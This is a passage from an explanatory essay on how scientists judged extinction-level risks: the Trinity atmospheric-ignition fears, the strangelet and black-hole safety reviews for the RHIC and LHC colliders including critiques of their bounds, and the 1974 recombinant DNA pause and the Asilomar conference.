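AI Impacts concludes that Compton probably did decide that a three-in-a-million chance of extinction was acceptable, because he never disputed Buck's article. He lived three more years and was still giving lectures in the month before he died, so he was well enough to object. But his silence is weak evidence, because he may not have read the published article closely or thought a Sunday supplement worth correcting, and nobody is known to have asked him about the number.

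Bethe's denial also has weaknesses. He was not present when Buck spoke to Compton, and he misremembered the date of the interview by more than ten years. He knew what the calculations showed, but not necessarily what Compton believed. In a comment that Horgan added to his 2023 column, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the concerns that physicists still had in 1945. Wellerstein doesn't fully accept Ellsberg's argument that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted, but he thinks Ellsberg shows that nobody could simply dismiss the idea as nonsense at the time.

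Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the danger was still "spooking" in Compton's mind when he gave the interview. If so, Compton might well have spoken of a small remaining chance, which makes Buck's article easier to believe. But he would have been a poor source for the claim that a calculation had produced a particular number.

So Compton may have told Buck that he would have stopped the project if the risk had exceeded some tiny figure, and three in a million may have been his example. It is much less likely that anyone calculated a probability and found it just under that limit. The wartime result in the laboratory's official history was a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and turning that ratio into a chance of three in a million would also require an estimate of how likely the theory was to be wrong.

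Buck may have misunderstood a different kind of probability. Physicists use tiny probabilities in problems like this one, such as the chance that two nuclei will fuse when they collide, and Batzel's letter includes one. A listener with no scientific training could have mistaken such a number for the chance that the world would end. No document shows that this happened, but it would fit Bethe's complaint.

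### How "impossible" and "unlikely" can both be right

Bethe's statement that ignition was impossible can be consistent with other people's small probabilities, because his statement can describe ignition itself while theirs describe confidence in the calculation. Similarly, whether a particular thirty-digit number divides exactly by seven is not a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't done the division could reasonably put the probability at one in seven. After dividing and finding a remainder, the same person would answer no, while allowing for a small chance of an arithmetic mistake. The size of that allowance depends on how carefully the person has checked, not on the number itself.

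The same is true of the atmosphere. Air on Earth cannot sustain a nuclear fire, so even a million Trinity tests would not have ignited it. In that sense Bethe was right that probabilities were not involved. But Compton and Oppenheimer had to decide before they had all the evidence, and for them the question was how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

Bethe sometimes answered that second question. According to Time, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee soon after the war that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In his 1946 article he granted that some scientists might see a "remote chance" that the concepts of theoretical physics were wrong in a way that would invalidate the prediction. By 1976 physicists had repeated the calculation several times, so Bethe had good reason to sound more certain. Wellerstein notes that in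 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo it from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

It is very hard to say what probability the physicists should have given in July 1945. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online discussion that imagines a scientist facing the decision that April, includes a guess of 0.00000000000001%. Another participant replied that the models of the time could not justify so much confidence. The reply is sound, because a number that small leaves almost no room for an error in the theory. Even three in a million implies that, among a million arguments as good as this one, only about three would be wrong, and nobody had a track record that could support such a figure.

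This kind of uncertainty doesn't show that the test was reckless. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected that evidence can never prove anything about the world strictly impossible, so the mere possibility of ignition was not enough to decide whether to set off the bomb, even with stakes that high. A rule against every action that might conceivably end the world would forbid nearly everything. The physicists didn't need to be certain that ignition was impossible, but they did need good reasons to think it very unlikely.

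In Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer tells General Groves that the chances of destroying the world are "near zero", and Groves is unhappy with the "near". Wellerstein thinks the film makes it reasonably clear that the scientists did not expect the atmosphere to ignite, while showing why a non-scientist might find their answer unnerving. The film is less accurate in having Oppenheimer take the problem to Albert Einstein, who had no part in the Manhattan Project. Nolan said he replaced Compton with Einstein because audiences know who Einstein is.

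### Was there a calculation before the test?

How confident the physicists could be in July 1945 depends on what they had already worked out, and retellings get this wrong in opposite directions. Matheny wrote that physicists did not do the calculations showing that ignition was impossible until after Trinity. He concluded that people should assess the risks of new technologies, including AI in missile warning systems, before using them. The advice is sensible, but Trinity is a poor example of the failure he describes, because physicists had been working on the question since 1942.

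Hot Air made the opposite mistake by dating LA-602 before the test, and a participant in *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* quotes the same date. Both errors probably come from treating LA-602 as the only calculation. A writer who assumes that a safety report must come before the test will date it too early, which makes the physicists' preparations look better documented than they were. Knowing that the report dates from August 1946, another writer may conclude that nobody had checked before then, which makes the physicists look reckless.

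### Heisenberg, Hitler and the burning Earth

In a companion story, Hitler gave up on an atomic bomb partly because the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that it would not destroy the Earth. This makes Hitler seem more careful with the planet than the Americans were at Trinity. The story comes from *Inside the Third Reich*, the memoirs of Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, published in English in 1970.

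Speer recalled asking Heisenberg in 1942 whether scientists could be completely sure of controlling a fission reaction once it had started. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star, and sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

Speer was asking about runaway fission, whereas the danger Teller raised at Berkeley was fusion in the air. Ball writes that Speer and Hitler barely understood the science they were discussing. Speer's passage does not show that Heisenberg believed in the danger, since a physicist may decline to promise absolute certainty about a machine nobody has built.

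Speer's account, written long after the war, is evidence that Hitler disliked the idea, but it does not show that this was why he made his decision. The usual explanation is that German scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket instead. Inside Science also attributes the decision largely to logistics.

The other half of the contrast, that the Americans kept the danger from their leaders, is also uncertain. Future and Cosmos says there is no record of the scientists telling any president about it. But AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the risk "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", after which officials kept noticing it and sending the question back. So some people in the government knew about the fear, whether or not it reached the president.

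## Were fears that a collider would destroy the Earth ever answered?

Physicists did answer the fears about colliders, which drive two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light, but their answer was much better in 2008 than in 1999. The popular story often merges the two episodes. In 1999 people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island would produce dangerous particles, mainly strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that might convert everything they touched. The fears in 2008 were mainly about microscopic black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists had good theoretical grounds for thinking RHIC safe, but at first they overstated the evidence from astronomy. By the time the LHC was ready, they had found stronger evidence in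 the survival of very dense stars.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The first scare began on the letters page of Scientific American in July 1999, when a reader, W. L. Wagner, raised the subject of black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and brought up strangelets. As Dar, De Rújula and Heinz recall in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Wilczek compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that would freeze an ocean on contact. He also called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his comments set off a surge of questions from journalists. The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the newspaper's article contained nothing inflammatory and covered only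 what physicists had already discussed in print.

The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet would be a small lump of strange matter. Despite extensive searches, nobody had found definitive evidence of one by 2025, according to *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025).

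A strangelet with a positive electric charge would be harmless. It would surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stay where it was. A negative one would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. The larger strangelet might then be positive until it captured enough electrons to become negative again and attract another nucleus. If nothing stopped this cycle, the Earth could become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

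Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They finished by the end of September 1999 and later published a revised version. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* set out four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

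The reviewers found it hardest to see how RHIC could make a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, while a collision between gold nuclei is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier experiments had shown that each proton or neutron added to a clump makes the clump about fifty times rarer, and that strange quarks make it rarer still. The reviewers used these results to calculate that a negative strangelet about as heavy as a neon nucleus would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one such strangelet in that time was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. They considered this a generous overestimate because it assumed that any clump with the right ingredients would turn into strange matter.

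### The cosmic-ray argument and its loophole

That calculation depends on theories of how quarks behave, which might be wrong. For evidence that relied less on theory, physicists turned to cosmic rays, the fast nuclei that constantly arrive from space. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and his co-authors estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei there about 60 billion times a second, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions over the Moon's lifetime, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter. If so many collisions have done no harm, a few hundred billion more should be safe.

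Dar and his co-authors, two of whom worked at CERN, pointed out a possible flaw in the argument from the Moon's survival. When two identical cars crash head-on at the same speed, the wreckage stays where they met, but when a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides down the road. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might emerge slowly and settle in the surrounding material. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so a strangelet made that way would fly onward at close to the speed of light and almost certainly break up against other nuclei before it could stop. The Moon might therefore have survived even if slow strangelets were deadly.

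To close this gap, Dar and colleagues looked for head-on collisions in nature. Two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet in space, and the debris moves slowly. Strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until that gas formed a new star. They would then consume the star, releasing more energy than the visible explosion of a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. The three physicists concluded that the chance of making a slow, dangerous strangelet in a single RHIC collision was below 10⁻¹⁹. This limits the chance to at most 2 in a billion for each year of running, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

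They also considered strangelets that might take billions of years to consume a star, which astronomers would find harder to notice. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the bound became a hundred times weaker.

Jaffe and colleagues thought Dar's group had been too cautious about which collisions could make strangelets, but they also reported a new loophole. A strangelet might last long enough to start growing in a laboratory, yet decay in space long before reaching a star. They conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They did not think this mattered much, because losing a source of evidence about strangelets does not make strangelets more likely.

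### 120 expected deaths

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even the bounds that held up were less reassuring than they looked. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he took the main bound from Dar's group, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, and multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive to get 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound could not show by itself that the experiment was acceptable.

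| Evidence | Collisions assumed able to make strangelets | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
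| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Stars (Dar and colleagues) | Very heavy nuclei on each other, at RHIC's energies | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars, if they are consumed slowly (Dar and colleagues) | Very heavy nuclei on each other, at RHIC's energies | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |

These are all upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. The bounds differ so much because they rest on different assumptions, and their range doesn't indicate how likely those assumptions are. Jaffe's group took the 2 in 100 billion figure very seriously because they expected lower-energy collisions to be better at making strangelets and thought iron was nearly as suitable as gold.

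Kent's published article misquoted the 1 in 100,000 bound as twice its actual value, and he corrected it in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried it. In the same correction, Kent explained that the Moon's survival is weak evidence against a risk right at the bound. The reviewers had assumed a rate at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected over the Moon's whole history, and at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Ruling out a rate with 95% confidence, a common standard in statistics, would require bounds about three times weaker.

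The first version of the Brookhaven review made a much stronger claim, even though its bounds were ten times weaker than the revised ones. It said that chances of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, Busza's group removed the phrase. The new version says "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptible upper limit", and presents the theoretical arguments as the main case for safety, with the evidence from cosmic rays as additional support.

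Changing the wording corrected the paper, but Kent thought it left a problem for the public. He understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the original arguments, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the first version.

Dar's group had also claimed that their bound made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But the bound allows a risk of 2 in a billion a year, which over 500 million years adds up to about one expected catastrophe, so the Earth could still probably be destroyed in that time. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three authors, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent did so to test whether the bound was strong enough to rely on alone, which is a sound use of the multiplication, though it would be absurd to read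 the result as a forecast of 120 deaths.

It is harder to say how strong a bound would have been enough. Kent compared the collider's risk with the limit in British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk to a small group of people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole population would require a risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations would make the limit stricter. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which would accept a man-made risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, since people do not normally accept an avoidable danger just because a natural one is larger. He admitted that his own standard might hold up useful research, but argued that scientists and the public should settle on a limit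 before an experiment is ready to start.

### Why survival alone is weak evidence

The collider reviews also considered vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision could create a bubble of a different kind of space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and his co-authors estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies had occurred in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached us. Since no bubble had arrived, they put the chance of RHIC creating one below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

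Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that observer selection makes our survival so far falsely reassuring. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask about it would be living in a region that had been lucky so far. Seeing no bubble of vacuum decay approaching isn't reassuring either, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as its light.

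For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom proposed looking at things whose destruction people would survive, such as other planets and distant stars. For vacuum decay, they instead reasoned that if it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble had reached their part of space. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They assumed that nature triggers these disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, which gave an upper limit of 1 in 10¹² a year on the risk from colliders.

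Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the calculation contained a fundamental error. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If the danger is the same at every date, planets that form early and late are equally likely to survive long enough for intelligent life to evolve, so we can't infer the danger from the Earth's age. This objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, which could wipe out a region before any planet formed there. But Kent also rejected the factor of a thousand, because it falls to about ten under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. His criticisms undermine the figure of 1 in 10¹², but the warning about survival still holds, whether or not anyone can calculate a better number.

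### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers dismissed the possibility that RHIC could make black holes. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one, and called anything close to that strength a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. By 2001, however, theorists were discussing how the LHC might make black holes. Some theories proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small for anyone to have noticed, in which gravity becomes far stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC's collisions might be powerful enough. Most physicists thought this possible but unlikely, and many hoped to see it.

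Physicists expected any black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and one small enough for the LHC to make should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly, and critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and a black hole stayed inside the Earth, swallowing matter.

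CERN commissioned a new safety review from five physicists, four of them on its own staff. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already subjected the Earth to about 100,000 times as many collisions at the LHC's energy or above as the machine would produce in its planned lifetime. It also acknowledged that strangelets or black holes created by cosmic rays would tend to move faster than any created at the LHC. A strangelet that moved too fast would break up, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC could stay.

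Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave the detailed answer in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They assumed, against their own expectations, that black holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down in ordinary matter and stop inside the Earth, or in the Sun if they were too heavy for the Earth to stop. Both bodies have lasted for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

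The remaining danger was a black hole that lost its charge but did not evaporate. Physicists know of no consistent theory that would allow this, since losing charge and evaporating depend on similar quantum effects. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, the black holes would probably keep their charge, and the cosmic-ray argument would apply to them.

Giddings and Mangano considered neutral, stable black holes anyway. They calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth, which depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, the black hole would grow so slowly that it would do no serious harm before the Sun died. If the distance is larger, the Earth could be in danger much sooner. In one version of six-dimensional space-time, a black hole might consume the planet in tens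 of thousands of years.

For these cases they turned to white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of stars, which pack about as much matter as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have created such black holes in white dwarfs, and the black holes would have consumed the stars long ago, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This rules out every case in which gravity returns to normal only beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The slow-growth argument covers distances up to 20 nanometres, so the two ranges overlap and no dangerous case remains.

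Neutron stars, which are even denser, provided another check. Their strong magnetic fields deflect or slow many cosmic rays, so the paper considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays could make black holes in the companion, and some of these would fly into the neutron star and stop there. At every uncertain step, the paper used the assumption least favourable to safety, such as the fastest possible black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in a star.

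The evidence from white dwarfs also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised. If black holes were destroying distant stars, people on Earth would still be here to see that old white dwarfs were missing.

Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, separately summarised the reasons for ruling out a disaster. Rainer Plaga disagreed in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), objecting that Giddings and Mangano had ignored another theoretical approach to how black holes evaporate. They replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). Giddings and Mangano's method became a model for later safety studies. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied the same kind of analysis to a proposed collider with about seven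 times the LHC's energy.

The LHC would also collide lead nuclei, which raised concerns about strangelets again. Dar's group had warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC. The same reasoning could then rule out only risks above about 1 in 10,000 a year. By 2008 physicists had measurements from RHIC. Ellis and colleagues reported that these fitted a simple model in which higher energies make strangelets less likely, so the LHC should produce fewer than RHIC, if either could produce any.

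### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on both of the main 2008 studies, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The physicists never published such a figure. The figure would be hard to defend, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is surely much larger.

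Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only figure a safety report can give. P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument contains a serious flaw. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The calculation is

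(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the estimate in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's estimate further would hardly change the total.

Serious flaws do occur. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument that Dar's group made from supernovae. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far more than the risk of 2 in a billion a year it was meant to establish.

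"Probing the Improbable" applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept a risk equal to 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's had a serious flaw, the chance of a catastrophe if CERN's argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. The paper found no justification for assuming so low a figure without further work, and said the then-current safety report should not be the last word.

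This may be too harsh. A mistake in an engineer's report on a sound bridge doesn't make the bridge fall down. Even if Giddings and Mangano had misjudged white dwarfs, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes that failed to evaporate and somehow lost their charge. These are reasons to think that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is very small, although nobody can calculate exactly how small.

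Ord and his co-authors nevertheless praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Arguments are seldom fully independent, however, and Kent had warned that the astronomical bounds for RHIC relied on some of the same theory as the other arguments. For the LHC, the argument from evaporation relies on quantum theory, while the argument from white dwarfs depends mainly on how matter falls into a black hole over larger distances, which physicists understand well.

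### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC also went to court, but by late 2009 no lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the collider was safe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, in which the plaintiffs sought an order to stop the machine. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in Switzerland and France, which made it hard to sue there.

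A judge who reached that question would have struggled to find a neutral expert. Johnson points out that anyone qualified to testify might depend on particle physics for a career or fear being swallowed by a black hole. The dismissal is therefore not evidence that the fears were foolish, though people can easily mistake it for that.

### Cranks and laughing physicists

Brookhaven and CERN both commissioned detailed reviews, and physicists found most of the important weaknesses in the safety arguments themselves. De Rújula's own group exposed the gap in the usual cosmic-ray argument, and Kent worked at Cambridge and had support from CERN while he wrote his 2003 critique. Some physicists were dismissive, as De Rújula was about Kent's arithmetic. But the popular version, in which cranks panicked about black holes and physicists laughed at them, leaves out the reviews and the criticism from within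 physics.

Kent objected that physicists had decided for everyone else how much risk was acceptable, and had used weak bounds to reassure the public. That objection would have been fair even if the risk was zero. He never argued that a disaster was likely, and in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he noted that the flaws he had found in the astronomical bounds did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

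Physicists ruled out the danger from black holes at the LHC by calculation before they switched on the machine. They probably ruled out the danger from strangelets at RHIC beforehand too, but that case rested more heavily on theory when the experiments began in 2000. The absence of a disaster at either collider doesn't show that it was silly to ask about the danger.

Even Wagner, whose letter started the first scare, doesn't quite fit the stereotype of a crank. He suggested to the Brookhaven reviewers that a positively charged strangelet might also grow without limit by fusing with nearby atoms. They calculated that this would not happen, but they thanked him and Kent for correspondence about strangelets that decay before they can reach a star, the possibility that weakened the bound from supernovae.

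## What happened when biologists paused recombinant DNA research?

Biologists paused a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in July 1974. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the research could go ahead under strict rules, which they relaxed over the following years as no new disease appeared. Physicists had been able to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody had the data to calculate how dangerous an altered microbe might be. The biologists therefore guessed at the precautions they needed and planned to correct them later. Retellings usually end with the meeting and leave out a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council imposed its own pause. The local rules that resulted may have helped the biotechnology industry grow.

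### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to study how genes work in mammals. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, his laboratory joined DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from lambda phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The next step was to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is used by biologists because it multiplies quickly. The bacteria would then make millions of copies of the SV40 genes.

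In June 1971 Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, described this plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. It alarmed her teacher, the virologist Robert Pollack, because SV40 causes cancer in hamsters. If *E. coli* carrying its genes escaped, the bacteria might spread from person to person and start an epidemic of cancer. Pollack telephoned Berg, who at first thought the objection outrageous. Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute, recounts how Berg consulted friends and colleagues and couldn't convince himself that there was no risk. He would have accepted the risk for himself, but did not think he should decide for the people around him. At the end of the year he postponed the experiment.

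Few other laboratories could have joined DNA from different organisms at the time, because the method needed six enzymes that most of them didn't have. Mertz then found a way to do it with two. One of them, EcoRI, cuts DNA at particular places and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut, so pieces from two different organisms will join. Mertz later said that this turned a job for Stanford into something a bright high-school student might manage.

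Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, soon joined pieces of two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy separately from the rest of their genes. They put the result into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria copied it. Later Cohen's laboratory did the same with a frog gene.

### The letter of 1974

Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy chose Berg to lead a committee. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking Berg and Cohen for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these laboratories were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

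In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids. The letter only advised care with a third kind, splicing animal DNA into bacteria. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

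The letter did not use the word "moratorium", and nobody had the power to enforce one. Many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It helped that the field was small enough for the organisers to know nearly everyone in it.

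### Who went to Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Many of the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments themselves, because the organisers had invited scientists who were using recombinant DNA or considering it. They also invited people chosen by the session chairmen and experts who could help assess the hazards.

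Few critics of the research attended the meeting. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist, belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. He received an invitation only after Pollack turned down a place and suggested him. Beckwith also declined, because he did not want to be the only person there who thought all the work should stop. His group sent an open letter comparing the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes.

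The participants spent most of the first three days on technical talks and agreed on little. On the third evening several lawyers addressed them. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar, told the scientists that deciding how much risk was acceptable was an ethical judgement they were not competent to make alone. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, warned that they and their universities could face lawsuits for millions of dollars, with juries deciding the outcome. Berg told Grace that these talks changed the result dramatically. The organisers finished a draft that night, and the participants had to vote on it before they left the site at noon.

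The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it. When one of them, the biologist Sydney Brenner, asked for one anyway, no more than five or six people raised their hands against any part of the draft. Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, were among them. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the vote may overstate how much the scientists agreed.

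### What the meeting decided

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, though these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory, for example by filtering the air. Biological containment uses bacteria that can hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory, and equally limited viruses or plasmids to carry the new genes.

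| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
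| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or most animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside than outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that might create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste | Rigorously tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |
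| Too high for now | Using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, using toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful | No existing facility good enough | No existing strain good enough |

The scientists relied mainly on biological containment, the use of weakened strains, which they expected to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". But those strains did not exist yet, and Cohen compared relying on them to waiting for the Messiah. The scientists also wrote in their statement that the rules should be strictest at first and change as people learned more, and they acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they seemed.

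### What they left off the agenda

At the opening session the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of the genetic engineering of people. The zoologist Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, told Distillations that Baltimore also ruled out commercial uses. Berg later defended the choice, saying there was too little time and such uses were still speculative. The scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff are among those who have since criticised this narrow scope.

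These subjects came up anyway. One of the working groups called military use perhaps the greatest danger and wanted a treaty to ban it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, reports emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, as both Baltimore and Berg believed, but it also meant that the meeting did nothing about weapons, which proved a more real danger than the accidents.

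The meeting also had more to do with commerce than its agenda implied. The drug company Eli Lilly sent people because it hoped to make insulin with the new technique. A few weeks earlier, Berg had learned that Stanford was applying for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and he was furious. Cobb thinks that if the journalists had found out, the meeting would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich, and might have collapsed. The patent went on to earn $250 million, according to *The Biorisk Question*, an article from the biotechnology company Asimov.

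### The guidelines

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on the discussions at Asilomar. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least strict, to P4. An institution that broke them could lose its grants, but they did not bind privately funded companies. Baltimore told Grace that industry followed the guidelines anyway.

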